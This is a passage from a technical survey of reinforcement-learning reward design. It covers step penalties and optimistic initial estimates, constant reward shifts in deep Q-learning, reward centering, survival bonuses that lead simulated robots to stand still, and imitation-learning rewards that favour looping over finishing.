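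An agent could not do this just by remembering which actions it has tried. Koenig also considers an agent that always takes the action it has tried least often in the current state. In his version of the corridor, that agent can need exactly as many steps as random choice needs on average, because it tries each wrong move as often as the right one, however far along the corridor it is. Q-learning does better because its update includes max Q(s′, a′), the best estimate in the next state. Estimates are low in well-explored states and still zero in unexplored ones, so moves towards unexplored states get higher estimates than moves back. This difference passes back along the corridor one state per visit.

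The general bound is cubic in the number of states, n. A maze without duplicate actions has at most n actions in each state, so at most n² in all. In the worst case the agent must test almost all of them before it finds the goal, and after a bad action it may need up to about n steps to get back to a state with untested actions, so the total grows as n³. The bound applies to deterministic mazes in which every state can be reached from every other. With two actions per state, as in the corridor, the growth is only quadratic.

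Koenig and Simmons, in *Exploration with and without a Map*, show that no method that starts without knowledge of the maze can improve on cubic growth across all mazes. They construct a maze with n states in which any such method can need at least (n³ − n)/6 steps, or 1,330 for 20 states. This includes an agent that draws a map as it goes, because it can't plan through actions whose effects it has never seen. A map can still save many steps in particular mazes. In another example, with 101 states, Q-learning can need 62,475 steps, while a version that keeps a map and takes the shortest known route to each untried action needs at most 3,974.

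Optimistic starting estimates have the same effect under a goal reward. Because the agent collects the reward of 1 only once, a starting estimate of 1 is high enough, well below the 10 given by the general rule at γ = 0.9. A step that doesn't reach the goal then multiplies an estimate by 0.9, whereas under the penalty it would subtract 1. Koenig proves that the two agents choose the same actions until they reach the goal, provided they break ties the same way, so the cubic bound applies to both. The penalty therefore works because it makes every attainable return lower than the starting estimate of zero. If the estimates started at −100 in the 20-move corridor, with γ = 0.9, the penalty wouldn't encourage exploration, because the first trial of any action would raise that action's estimate.

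### Deep Sea

In the resetting corridor, neither action has a larger penalty than the other. Osband and colleagues devised a harder test, Deep Sea, in which the small immediate rewards favour the wrong action. The agent starts in the top left corner of a square grid with N rows and N columns. At every step it moves down one row and either left or right. Moving right gives a reward of −0.01/N, moving left gives 0, and reaching the bottom right corner gives 1. The agent reaches that corner only by moving right at every step.

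With N = 20, each move to the right gives a reward of −0.0005, and the full route has a return of 1 − 0.01 = 0.99. An agent that moves at random finds the treasure in about one episode in a million, or once in about 21 million steps. This is ten times as many steps as in the corridor, because after a wrong move the agent must sink to the bottom before it can start again.

Greedy learning makes the problem worse. If the estimates start at zero, the first move to the right in any cell lowers its estimate to −0.0005, while the estimate for moving left stays at 0 however often the agent takes it. Once the agent has tried both moves in every cell, left ranks first everywhere. An ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 then moves right with probability 0.05 at each step, so the chance of 20 such moves in a row is about one in 10²⁶. Koenig and Simmons's penalty lowers an action's rank each time the agent takes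 it without making progress, but moving left in Deep Sea carries no penalty, so it never loses rank.

Starting every estimate at 1 removes the difficulty that random exploration has with this task, at least for a table with α = 1 and no discounting. The agent can reach 210 cells, each with two actions, so 420 estimates in the table matter. In each episode, the last optimistic estimate on the agent's path drops to its exact value, because every estimate after it is already exact. After at most 420 episodes, the agent's path has no optimistic estimates left and leads to the treasure.

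### Tests of reward encodings

Koenig and Simmons proved worst-case results, and later researchers have tested whether the encoding matters in practice. In *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022) ran Q-learning on a line of 60 states, where the agent started at the left end and the goal was at the right. They set γ to 0.95 and the starting estimates to zero. They compared a reward of 1 at the goal, a penalty of 1 per step, and both together, scoring each agent by the number of steps on which its top-ranked action was correct. The penalty and the combination did about equally well, and both clearly beat the goal reward alone.

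Random search isn't very slow in this line, because a wrong move sets the agent back only one step, and it finds the goal in about 3,500 steps. A second effect favours the penalty. Sowerby and colleagues measure the action gap, the difference in value between the best action and the next best. In the state farthest from the goal, one wasted step delays the goal reward, which lowers its discounted value by 0.05 × 0.95⁵⁹, or 0.0024. With a penalty on each step, the same wasted step adds one more −1 at the end of the route, which lowers the value by 0.95⁵⁹, or 0.0485. That gap is 20 times as large, so the learner can tell the two actions apart with less accurate estimates. This helps after the agent has found the goal and is separate from the effect on exploration.

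Rewarding progress gave mixed results. When the researchers marked every third state as a subgoal and reduced the penalty there from 1 to 0.7, the agent learned more slowly than with the step penalty and goal reward alone. It learned faster when the subgoal rewards increased closer to the goal. Results also varied with dense rewards, which have a different value in every state. The agent did well with a dense reward that the researchers had optimized for a wide action gap and much worse with one whose gap was near zero, even though both made the same route optimal.

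Matignon and colleagues tested starting estimates in a 20 × 20 maze where a mouse looks for cheese. Each move goes in the intended direction only 60% of the time. The reward is 1 for reaching the cheese and 0 otherwise, so the threshold is zero. Mice with positive starting estimates found the cheese sooner in the first trials than mice that started at zero. They then took longer routes for a while because they were still trying other paths, and this lasted longer when the starting estimates were higher. The researchers report no runs with negative starting estimates, because those mice took too long to reach the cheese.

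A penalty can lose its benefit, as happened when the mouse received minus the square of its distance to the cheese. All rewards were negative, and the mouse explored well at first. After some trials, it began to get caught in dead ends close to the cheese, because leaving one meant moving to states with lower estimated values. Potential-based shaping, which rewards progress without changing the best policy, avoids some of these problems but not all. Matignon and colleagues also tried a reward that rose only near the cheese. It sped up learning when it covered about six steps, but a wider version included dead ends, and the mouse's performance worsened after about 80 trials.

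In their other task, the agent had to swing a pendulum upright with a motor too weak to lift it directly. With a reward of 1 near the top and 0 elsewhere, raising the starting estimates from 0 to just 0.1 made the task much easier to learn. The researchers then used the height of the tip as the reward, which is positive in the upper half of the circle and negative in the lower half. With starting estimates of zero, the agent explored in the lower half but repeated itself in the upper half, where it most needed to learn how to balance, a result the researchers called disappointing.

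*Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent comparison of Q-learning with planning methods. Every move in its grid mazes carried the same penalty, so a greedy agent favoured actions it had not tried. In one maze with many obstacles, the greedy agent found the best route in an average of 0.17 seconds of computing time, against 1.28 seconds for an agent that moved at random. In an open grid with a distant goal and no obstacles, the random agent found the goal first. The penalty makes a greedy agent search thoroughly, which slows it down when almost any wandering would reach the goal.

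The greedy agent also learned only the values it needed and never obtained correct values for every state of that maze, whereas an agent that explored on 90% of its steps always did. Another agent first walked through the whole maze and then computed the shortest route with Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard planning method. This agent was about 135 times faster than greedy Q-learning and used about 23 times fewer moves. Q-learning with a good reward encoding is much better than random search, but far from the best available method for a small deterministic maze.

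Georgiev and colleagues warn about discounting when penalties differ between moves. Take six positions in a row, numbered 0 to 5, with the goal at 5 and a penalty of x + 1 for a move from position x. Walking from 0 to the goal incurs a total penalty of 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15, while bumping against the wall at position 0 incurs a penalty of 1 per step forever. Without discounting, walking to the goal is better. At γ = 0.9, the total discounted penalty is about 11.4 for the walk and only 10 for the wall, so the best policy is never to reach the goal. A designer who sets larger penalties for harder ground can therefore make staying put the best policy without noticing. A uniform penalty can't cause this, because reaching the goal ends the episode and always avoids the remaining penalties.

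### Chance, and the price of trying everything

The guarantee for optimistic starting estimates assumes that outcomes don't vary. When they do, a few unlucky trials can make a greedy agent permanently abandon a good action, as in a bandit. Lim and DeJong, in *Towards Finite-Sample Convergence of Direct Reinforcement Learning*, show that a small, constant learning rate limits this problem. After any given update, the estimates are then very unlikely to be more than a chosen margin below the true values. For returns of up to 10, γ = 0.9, a margin of 1 and a 5% risk of error per update, their proof requires a rate of about 0.00005. They got good results with 0.05 in their own experiments, so most tasks may allow a much higher rate than the proof does.

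One of those experiments separates the two thresholds described earlier. The agent starts in a corridor with a reward of 10 at one end and a reward of 1 at the other. Only one action moves it towards the 10. That action works 80% of the time, and any failure sends the agent back to the start. Every other action leads towards the 1 and nearly always works. Agents with low starting estimates, zero or slightly above, soon settled on the smaller reward. Although they took random actions 10% of the time, they needed an extremely large number of trials to get away from it. An agent that always chose at random did better. An agent with optimistic starting estimates learned the better route, and its advantage grew exponentially with the length of the corridor.

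Initial estimates slightly above zero are enough to make an agent cross states that give no reward, but not to make it leave a goal that gives a reward of 1. In a similar corridor with only one goal, low positive estimates worked better than optimistic ones because the agent had less optimism to unlearn. Unlearning can be slow, because if an action gives no reward and leads back to the same state, then with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9 each trial lowers its estimate by just 1%, and lowering it from 10 to 1 takes about 230 trials.

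Optimism also makes an agent try actions that a sensible person would skip. *Optimistic Simulated Exploration as an Incentive for Real Exploration* (Danihelka, 2009) describes a maze with 3,277 states and four actions in each. The agent began with a known 217-step route and had to find the shortest one, which took 203 steps. With optimistic starting estimates, it found this route after 19,673 steps, but by then it had visited 3,201 states and tried all four actions in almost all of them.

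Danihelka's alternative agent assumed that an action would have the same effect in a new place as it had elsewhere, and tested possible shortcuts in simulation before walking them. The most efficient version found the shortest route in 2,830 steps and tried only 902 combinations of state and action. Success wasn't guaranteed, because the agent could miss a shortcut longer than the few moves it simulated, and it relied on the known route to locate the reward. But an agent that has to test every action in every state can't finish in a world without boundaries, and in a very large one it may use all its training time on places that don't matter. Tables of separate estimates are also impractical at that size, and once a neural network replaces the table, each update can change the estimates for states the agent has never visited.

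## Adding a constant to the reward of a deep Q-learning agent

A deep Q-network (DQN) replaces the table of estimates with a neural network that takes a state as input and outputs a Q-value for each action. This lets the agent handle states too numerous for a table, such as camera images or joint angles. The agent stores its past steps, draws random batches from them, and adjusts the network's weights so that its output for the action taken moves towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the same target as before.

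With the usual random starting weights, a new network outputs values close to zero. If no reward is negative, the true values can't be below zero, so the agent starts out pessimistic. A simple remedy is to subtract a constant from every reward without changing the network.

### How a shift acts on the Q-values

Suppose the designer adds b to every reward in a task without end. Whatever the agent does, its return changes by b + γb + γ²b + …, so

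Q_b(s, a) = Q(s, a) + b/(1 − γ).

Adding a constant to every reward changes every action's true value by the same amount, so the best action stays the best. With γ = 0.99, adding −0.5 lowers every true value by 50, and adding +0.5 raises it by 50.

The network's starting outputs are near zero whether the reward is shifted up or down. If the original values lie between 0 and 10, a shift of −0.5 puts them between −50 and −40. The starting outputs are then far too high, and the agent favours untried actions, as it does with optimistic initial values in a table. A shift of +0.5 puts the true values between 50 and 60, so the starting outputs are far too low and a greedy agent repeats the actions it has tried.

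A shift is equivalent to a change in the starting outputs. Let Q̃ be the shifted network's output minus b/(1 − γ). The error that drives training is then

r + b + γ max Q_b(s′, a′) − Q_b(s, a) = r + γ max Q̃(s′, a′) − Q̃(s, a),

because b + γb/(1 − γ) − b/(1 − γ) = 0. The right-hand side is the ordinary error with unshifted rewards. Training with b = −0.5 is therefore the same as training on the original rewards with a network whose outputs all start 50 higher.

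### A shift of −0.5 in sparse-reward tasks

Sun and colleagues, in *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping*, tested this on five tasks with sparse rewards. One was MountainCar, in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth in a valley to reach a flag on the hill. The other four were small grid mazes from the MiniGrid collection. Over ten runs per task, DQN with a shift of −0.5 outperformed plain DQN. Both used ε-greedy exploration, with ε falling from 0.9 to 0.05 over the first fifth of the episodes, so the shift helped even though the agents were already taking many random actions.

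In a separate test on plain mazes, the shift made little difference at sizes 2, 5 and 10 but helped at 15 and 20. Two simulated robot-arm tasks normally give a reward of −1 until the arm succeeds and 0 when it does. Adding 1 to these rewards, making them 0 and 1, made learning much slower, although this comparison had only four runs.

### When a novelty bonus gets in the way

Sun and colleagues then added random network distillation (RND), an exploration bonus for states that a trained network predicts poorly. In their version, the bonus starts near 1 for every state and falls towards 0 as states become familiar, so at first it acts like adding 1 to every reward. DQN with this bonus did worse than plain DQN.

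Subtracting 1 made the bonus range from 0 for new states to −1 for familiar ones, and DQN then performed better with the bonus than without it. Subtracting 1.5 helped further. The researchers tried constants from −0.05 to −10 and found that those between −1 and −2.5 greatly improved learning, while the largest shifts slowed it. At γ = 0.99, a shift of −10 requires the estimates to fall by about 1,000, which takes a long time when the reward for reaching the goal is only 1.

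Sun and colleagues argue that a bonus has no effect on an action until the agent has tried it, whereas optimism gives the agent a reason to try it. *Optimistic Exploration even with a Pessimistic Initialisation* (Rashid, Peng and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with an agent that has one state and two actions. Going left earns a reward of 0.1, going right earns 1, and both estimates start at zero. As in the one-state maze, a greedy agent that happens to go left first never tries right.

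Adding a bonus that starts at 1 and fades with repetition doesn't by itself make the agent try right. For simplicity, each estimate here equals the latest reward. The first step left earns 1.1, which makes left look even better. The bonus then fades, but the reward for left never drops below 0.1, so the agent keeps going left. If the rewards are also shifted by −1.5, the first step left earns −0.4. The estimate for right is still zero, so the agent tries right next and gets 0.5.

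Positive bonuses don't always hurt, though. Rashid and colleagues describe count-based bonuses as empirically successful for deep agents, including DQN, when rewards are sparse. These bonuses are typically β/√N, where N is the estimated number of visits and the designer chooses β. A small β produces a much smaller positive shift than RND's initial shift of 1, and random ε-greedy actions can produce some of the first visits. A positive bonus is therefore most likely to hurt a Q-learning agent when it is large, nearly uniform and combined with little random exploration.

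### Mixed shifts for walking robots

For robots with continuous actions, such as joint torques, Sun and colleagues used TD3, an algorithm that trains a separate policy network to output actions the Q-network rates highly. They gave it three Q-networks, which learned from the same stored steps but with reward shifts of −0.5, 0 and +0.5. For each episode, they picked one of the three at random to train the policy.

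After their different offsets are removed, the three networks' value estimates converge for actions the agent has tried often. The estimates still differ for rarely tried actions, because at γ = 0.99 the networks' effective starting values are 50 above, equal to, and 50 below the usual starting value. The policy therefore sometimes favors unfamiliar actions and sometimes familiar ones.

This method beat standard TD3 on all five simulated locomotion tasks, over ten runs each. It also beat two other versions with three Q-networks on most of the tasks. One was identical except that all its shifts were zero, so the extra networks alone don't explain the gain. Using seven networks or widening the range of shifts to ±1 made little difference.

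### Positive shifts when the agent can't experiment

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded steps. If its network overestimates the value of an action that the data don't cover, the agent can't correct the mistake by trying the action, and it may choose the action because of that mistake. Pessimism about untried actions is useful here, so the shift should be positive.

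Sun and colleagues added constants to the rewards used by two offline algorithms, BCQ and CQL, which already discourage actions outside the data. Each agent learned from 10,000 recorded steps. Positive constants improved performance, and negative ones made it worse. With BCQ, a positive constant also reduced a decline in performance that otherwise occurred during training.

The best constant varied widely between tasks. A shift of +8 worked in most of them, but one hopping task needed +1 and one walking task did better with +50. CQL already lowers its estimates for unfamiliar actions, and larger constants hurt its performance on that hopping task. The researchers chose these constants after comparing results, and they say they have no theory for setting them.

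### Do the starting values explain the whole gain?

The equivalence between shifts and starting values holds only if the task never ends. On the last step of an episode there is no next state, so the training target is simply r + b. Subtracting the offset b/(1 − γ), as before, gives

r + b − b/(1 − γ) = r − γb/(1 − γ).

With b = −0.5 and γ = 0.99, the second term adds 49.5 to the final reward. In a maze that ends at the goal, the shift therefore raises the starting outputs by 50 and makes reaching the goal worth 49.5 more relative to the other rewards. The increase in the goal's value is very large if the original goal reward was 1.

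The shortest route is still the best policy, but each wasted step now lowers the return by much more. Sowerby and colleagues found that wider gaps like these between the values of actions help a Q-learning agent even after it has found the goal. The extra reward can't affect the agent before it first reaches the goal, so a faster first arrival must come from the starting values. A faster rise in the success rate after that could come from the starting values or the wider gaps, and the results on MountainCar and the mazes don't separate the two effects.

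Sun and colleagues tested reward shifts on the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot whose standard episodes don't end early. The robot received a reward of 1 only on steps when it moved forward fast enough. Over eight runs, subtracting 0.5 from every reward sped up learning, and adding 0.5 slowed it down. Because the robot couldn't end an episode sooner, these results are better evidence for optimism than the maze results.

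They also tested a humanoid robot, whose episodes end when it falls. A shift of −5 raised its final performance by about 60%. Ending episodes early can't explain this gain either, because the shift reduced the reward the robot lost by falling. But a good humanoid policy receives a reward of about 5 per step, so the shift also brought its values close to zero, which can make them easier for a network to learn.

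### Choosing the settings of a search algorithm

*On the Importance of Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning-based Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2025) applies reward shifts to an agent that adjusts a genetic algorithm while it solves OneMax, a test problem where the algorithm must find a hidden string of n bits. The algorithm creates variants of its best guess, learns how many bits of each are correct, and keeps improvements. At every step the agent chooses λ, which sets how many variants the algorithm creates. The agent's reward is the increase in the number of correct bits minus the number of variants evaluated. An episode ends when the algorithm finds the string or reaches a time limit.

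The agent was a double DQN, a version of DQN that reduces overestimates. The table shows how many evaluations the best policies from ten training runs needed on average, where fewer is better.

| Constant added to the reward | 100 bits | 300 bits |
|---|---|---|
| +5 | 679 | 2,564 |
| 0 | 644 | 2,500 |
| −1 | 568 | 2,112 |
| −3 | 542 | 1,944 |
| −5 | 552 | 1,835 |
| Formula from theory | 583 | 1,883 |
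| Near-optimal policy | 531 | 1,725 |

Nguyen and colleagues blame the poor results without a shift on too little exploration. The agent often found a good policy early, then drifted towards λ = 1, the smallest setting, almost everywhere. With a shift of −3 on the 100-bit problem, its policy changed more during training and then improved steadily.

This explanation is doubtful for two reasons. Most rewards were negative even without a shift, so initial values near zero were already optimistic. Raising ε from 0.2 to as much as 0.5 also barely helped, even though it made the agent try many other settings.

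The shift may have worked by changing which policy was best. Each step uses about 2λ evaluations, so λ = 1 uses few per step but can take many steps. Suppose a slow policy takes 300 steps of 2 evaluations each, and a fast one takes 20 steps of 20 each. The fast policy uses fewer evaluations, 400 instead of 600. But at the researchers' discount factor of 0.99, the discounted penalty is about 190 for the slow policy and 364 for the fast one, so the slow policy has the higher return. Subtracting another 5 from the reward at each step raises the penalties to 666 and 455, which gives the fast policy the higher return. Georgiev and colleagues found the same problem in grids with unequal penalties.

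Discounting is probably only part of the explanation. Dividing every reward by n doesn't change the ranking of policies, but it reduced the 100-bit result from 644 to 584, so the size of the values also matters. A run with the original rewards and higher starting estimates would show how much optimism contributes by itself.

The best constant grew with the size of the problem, so Nguyen and colleagues also set it automatically, at minus one-fifth of the absolute value of the median reward during 10,000 random steps before training. This did about as well as the best fixed shift at most of the problem sizes they compared. The resulting policies needed 3,040 evaluations at 500 bits, compared with 3,237 for the formula from theory, but the formula was slightly better at 2,000 bits.

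### Optimism in a network that generalises

Unlike a table entry, a network's optimistic estimate for an action can fall before the agent tries that action, because all the network's estimates depend on the same weights. If training lowers the estimates for tried actions from 0 to −40, it may also lower the estimate for an untried action to −40, leaving the agent no reason to prefer it.

Rashid and colleagues illustrate this with ten small networks that all begin with an output of about 3 for every input. After training on a handful of data points, the networks differed greatly in their outputs for other inputs, and many of these outputs were no longer high. The researchers conclude that raising a network's initial outputs does not reliably make it explore. Subtracting a constant from the reward in an endless task is equivalent to raising those outputs, so the same objection applies.

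Sun and colleagues assume that the network's output stays near zero for actions very unlike those in its training data. They acknowledge that less unusual actions will get values between zero and those of tried actions. These values can still encourage exploration, because an untried action at −20 looks better than a tried one at −40. Their experiments suggest that some optimism often remains, but how much depends on the network and the task.

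Rashid and colleagues' solution keeps the optimism outside the network. Their method, OPIQ, uses

Q⁺(s, a) = Q(s, a) + C/(N(s, a) + 1)^M,

where N(s, a) counts how often the agent has taken action a in state s, and C and M are positive constants. An untried action gets the full C, however low the network's own estimate is. If rewards are at most 1 and γ = 0.99, setting C to 100 is enough to guarantee optimism when the network's estimates are no lower than zero. With M = 2, the addition falls from 100 to 25 after one visit and to about 11 after two.

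The agent uses Q⁺ both to choose actions and to calculate the value of the next state. The second use draws the agent back towards states where it hasn't tried every action. A bonus added only to the reward doesn't do this reliably, because it affects the values of untried actions only if the network happens to generalise it to them.

In sparse-reward tasks, OPIQ outperformed both DQN with an ordinary count-based bonus and simpler attempts to make a network start out optimistic. The researchers also proved that a table-based version explores efficiently, but can fail even in simple tasks if it doesn't choose actions optimistically. The method needs usable counts, and exact repeats are rare when states are images, so the agent has to group similar states and count visits to each group.

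### Subtracting the average reward

A constant can also slow learning by making the Q-values large. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a loop of three states, A, B and C, with a reward of 3 for the step from A to B and 0 for the other two steps. The average reward is 1 per step, and at γ = 0.99 the values of the states are 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99. The network has to learn the common level of 100 before the small differences between the states' values become clear.

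Reward centering removes this common level by subtracting an estimate of the agent's average reward from each reward, which leaves values of 1.01, −1.01 and −0.01. The simplest estimate is a running average. If the agent explores with one policy while learning about another, a running average reflects the rewards of the exploring policy, so Naik and colleagues adjust the estimate using the same error that updates the Q-values.

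They tested this on an endless task in which the agent accepts or rejects jobs for a group of servers. Shifting the rewards by constants between −8 and +8 substantially changed the performance of ordinary Q-learning, but with centering it performed about the same for every shift. At γ = 0.99, the learned values had a typical size of 268 without centering and 0.42 with it.

In *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025) extended the tests to four deep-learning algorithms and 15 simulated robot tasks. In some of these tasks, the simulator reset the robot after a fall and the rewards continued, so adding a constant to every reward didn't change which policy was best. Adding 100 badly hurt performance for almost every combination of algorithm and task. In one version of the half-cheetah task, TD3 lost 96% of its improvement over a random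 policy.

Subtracting 100 had similar effects, even though it should have made the agents optimistic. At γ = 0.99, either shift moves the true values by 10,000, and the difficulty of learning such large numbers seems to outweigh any benefit to exploration. So the sign of a shift is a useful guide to its effect only when the shift is moderate.

Centering removed the harm from these shifts. It also improved or maintained performance without a shift, with average gains of 9% for PPO, a widely used policy-learning algorithm, and 22% for TD3. In Naik and colleagues' smaller tasks, centering let agents use discount factors very close to 1 without losing performance. Wan and colleagues found that such high discount factors still often hurt performance in their larger tasks, though less than without centering.

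Centering also cancels a deliberate shift. If a designer subtracts 0.5 from every reward to make the agent optimistic, the estimated average gradually falls by 0.5 too, and the optimism disappears. Centering can do more harm in episodic tasks, where adding or subtracting a constant can change the task itself. For the same reason, Naik and colleagues don't expect Sun and colleagues' shifts to help in general, though they accept that the shifts helped in some of these tasks. They give the example of a maze with a reward of −1 per step until the agent reaches the goal. Centering would turn every reward into 0, making the shortest route no better than wandering forever.

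## Simulated walkers that stand still to collect a survival bonus

A constant reward on every step is neutral only if the agent can't influence how long the episode lasts. A walking robot can, because most simulators end the episode when it falls. It therefore has a reason to stay up if the constant is positive and to fall if it is negative.

Designers often add a positive constant, as a survival bonus, to teach balance. The best-known case is Humanoid, a benchmark in which a simulated humanoid robot must learn to run forward. Its original version gives a reward of 5 for every step on which the robot hasn't fallen, for up to 1,000 steps. The robot also gets a reward for forward speed and a small penalty for effort.

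### What a first attempt at walking costs

A robot that stands still for the whole episode earns a reward of 5,000, minus a small penalty for the effort of staying upright. A robot that tries to walk and falls at step 50 earns 250 plus a little for distance. To match standing still, it would have to earn another 95 per step from moving. The best policies described below earn about 6.6 per step from moving, so even a robot that walks at their speed has to stay upright for about 431 steps to overtake one that stands still.

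Without the bonus, standing still earns slightly less than zero, and a robot that staggers forward before it falls can earn more.

Discounting reduces the difference. At γ = 0.99, a bonus of 5 per step is worth 500 to a robot that stands for 1,000 steps and 198 to one that falls at step 50, so falling loses 60% of the bonus, instead of 95% without discounting. If the time limit is ignored, the bonus acts like a change in the reward for the last step, as a reward shift does in a maze that ends at the goal. Replacing the bonus of 5 with a penalty of 5γ/(1 − γ) = 495 for falling would be equivalent, and for a bonus of 1 the penalty would be 99.

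### Random search with the bonus removed

Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, encountered the standing problem while looking for the simplest method that could learn these tasks. Their policy is a single matrix M that multiplies the robot's state, such as its joint angles and speeds, to give the action. The policy contains no randomness, so all exploration comes from changes to the matrix.

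Training starts with every entry of M at zero. The algorithm draws a set of random changes δ and runs two episodes for each, one with a small multiple of δ added to M and one with it subtracted. It then updates the matrix:

M ← M + (α/(bσ)) Σ (r₊ − r₋)δ

Here r₊ and r₋ are the total rewards of the two episodes, α is the step size, b is the number of changes used and σ is the standard deviation of the totals. The algorithm drops the changes for which neither episode went well. It also rescales the robot's state so that every input has a similar range. The researchers couldn't train Humanoid at all without this step.

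Because the method compares whole episodes, a change that makes a standing robot fall at step 50 scores about 4,750 lower than one that leaves it standing, and the update moves M away from the change that caused the fall. With the bonus in place, the search found policies that kept the robot standing still for a thousand steps. Mania and colleagues describe these as likely local optima, meaning that any small change to the policy would lower its score, even though a very different policy would score higher.

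They subtracted the bonus during training and restored it when scoring the finished policies. The best Humanoid policy averaged 11,600, the highest score reported at the time. If it stayed upright throughout, 5,000 of that was the bonus and 6,600 came from moving. They did the same for three other robots with survival bonuses, and the best scores were 11,389 for the two-legged Walker2d, 5,146 for the four-legged Ant and 3,909 for the one-legged Hopper.

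These are the best results over many settings. In a larger test with 100 random seeds per task, the search succeeded about 70% of the time on most robots but only 20% of the time on Walker2d. Some humanoids hopped on one leg, walked backwards or moved in a swirl, so other local optima remained even without the bonus.

Even without the bonus, a robot that is moving forward loses reward when it falls, because it misses the distance it would have covered afterwards. But a robot that needs to experiment because it isn't making progress loses no reward by falling.

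The bonus also made some published results hard to interpret. Earlier studies measured how quickly an algorithm reached a score of 2,500 or 5,280 on Humanoid. A robot can reach 2,500 by standing still for about half an episode, and 5,280 is barely more than it gets for standing still for the whole episode. Mania and colleagues used a threshold of 6,000 instead.

The problem also occurs with neural network policies. Zhang, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Multitask Neuroevolution for Reinforcement Learning with Long and Short Episodes*, trained neural networks with evolution strategies, a related method that also changes a policy's weights at random and compares whole episodes. Their humanoid stood still until time ran out, and they too subtracted 5 from the reward at each step during training.

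Mania and colleagues suspect that the survival bonus was meant for policies that choose actions partly at random, which keep the robot moving even though it could collect the bonus by standing still.

### Bonuses of 0, 1 and 5

For other learners, removing the bonus can be a mistake. In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) trained a two-legged walker in a different simulator, PyBullet. They used TD3, the algorithm with a separate policy network described earlier. They tried survival bonuses of 0, 1 and 5, with ten runs each, and tested every policy without the bonus so the scores were comparable.

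With a bonus of 5, the walker balanced but never stepped forward. With no bonus, it learned to fall forward, and the researchers concluded that a basic gait was too hard to discover without one. The default bonus of 1 did clearly better than either.

A beginner that lunges forward earns a burst of reward before it hits the ground, because falling forward moves its body in the right direction. A more careful first step covers less distance and probably ends in a fall too. With a survival bonus of 1 per time step, staying up for 30 time steps instead of 20 earns 10 more, even if the walker gets no further. The bonus lets the learner improve its balance a little at a time, much as a dense reward would.

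*Survival Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar failure without a survival bonus. A humanoid trained only to reach a target lunged at it at full speed and collapsed on arrival. When the objective required it to remain at the target, it slowed down on the way and kept its balance. A four-legged robot trained only to reach the target overshot it but could turn round and come back, so the simpler objective was good enough for it. *TDMPBC* (2025) gives a reason for the difference: a humanoid that has fallen can't get up by itself, so it loses every later reward.

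The results for random search and TD3 don't contradict each other. Random search did very well on a two-legged walker with no bonus, but it keeps one set of weights for a whole episode and judges the total reward, whereas TD3 adds fresh noise to every action and learns from single steps. The simulators and policies also differed, so it isn't clear which difference made the bonus necessary. The effect of a bonus of 5 also depends on how much reward the robot can get by moving.

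Even a bonus of 1 can lead a walker to stand still if standing is easy enough. The policy in Reda and colleagues' walker normally sets joint torques, which it has to keep adjusting to stay upright. When the policy chose target angles for a built-in controller to hold, one fixed set of angles was enough to stand. Training got stuck on standing more often, and this walker was affected most. Without changing the reward, the researchers used larger random variations in the actions and, for the first 180,000 steps, started the walker in a wider range of poses.

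### Falls and time limits

An episode can also end because time runs out, and a learner shouldn't treat this like a fall. After a fall there is no more reward to collect, so the training target for the last action is the immediate reward r. At the time limit the robot is still standing and could have gone on, so the target should be r + γQ(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the policy would take in the next state s′.

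With a bonus of 5 per step and γ = 0.99, the value of standing indefinitely is 500. If the program treats step 1,000 as a fall, the target for that step is 5. The network usually isn't told the time step, so it receives targets of 5 and about 500 for almost identical situations. Reda and colleagues included the value of future rewards in the target at the time limit, as Pardo and colleagues had recommended in 2018, and TD3 improved significantly. The gains were largest for Ant and HalfCheetah, which reach the limit most often.

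Current simulators make this easier by reporting the two endings separately. *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information*, from the documentation of the driving simulator MetaDrive, lists separate "terminated" and "truncated" flags among the standard outputs of a step. Correct handling of time limits doesn't solve the standing problem, though, because the learner then gets an accurate value for standing still, and that value is high.

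The same mistake has the opposite effect when every step carries a penalty. An agent that wanders until time runs out seems to have escaped all later penalties.

### An accidental survival bonus in imitation learning

A survival bonus can also appear without anyone adding it. In adversarial imitation learning, the agent gets no reward from the task and learns from an expert's demonstrations instead. A second network, called the discriminator, estimates the probability D that a given state and action came from the expert, and the agent's reward increases with D.

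Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, pointed out that a common form of this reward, −log(1 − D), is never negative. It is 0.69 at D = 0.5 and near zero when D is near zero. Since the agent gets no reward after an episode ends, it gains from every extra step, whether or not it is imitating well.

To show how strong this effect is, they replaced the trained discriminator with one that always outputs 0.5, so every action in every state earned 0.69. If all episodes had the same length, the agent could learn nothing from this reward. But on Hopper, the agent scored about 1,000, a third of the expert's score, without seeing any demonstrations. It also beat behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to copy the expert's actions. Hopper's own scoring includes a survival bonus, so at least part of the 1,000 was for staying upright. A fairly good score on such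 a robot is therefore weak evidence that the discriminator has learned anything about the expert.

The other common reward, log D, is never positive, so it pushes the agent to end the episode. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) reports tests of this reward in small grid mazes. In the simpler mazes, where only the goal ended the episode, agents learned to reach it even with D fixed at 0.5, because each step gave a reward of -0.69. Other mazes had wrong ways to finish, such as stepping into lava or opening a door too early, and there the agents learned poor policies.

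### When looping beats finishing

An always-positive reward causes trouble when the agent is supposed to finish a task. Jena and colleagues consider a perfect discriminator that pays R for every action the expert would take and 0 for any other. Suppose the agent is one step from the goal. It can finish, which earns R and ends the episode. Or it can step back for nothing, step forward again for R, and repeat this forever, which is worth

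γR + γ³R + γ⁵R + … = γR/(1 − γ²).

Looping is at least as good as finishing if γ/(1 − γ²) ≥ 1, or γ + γ² ≥ 1, which holds when γ is at least 0.618. The length of the expert's path doesn't matter, because the agent earns the same reward on the way to the last step either way. The threshold is also the same if the agent loops only once before finishing, which is worth γR + γ²R.

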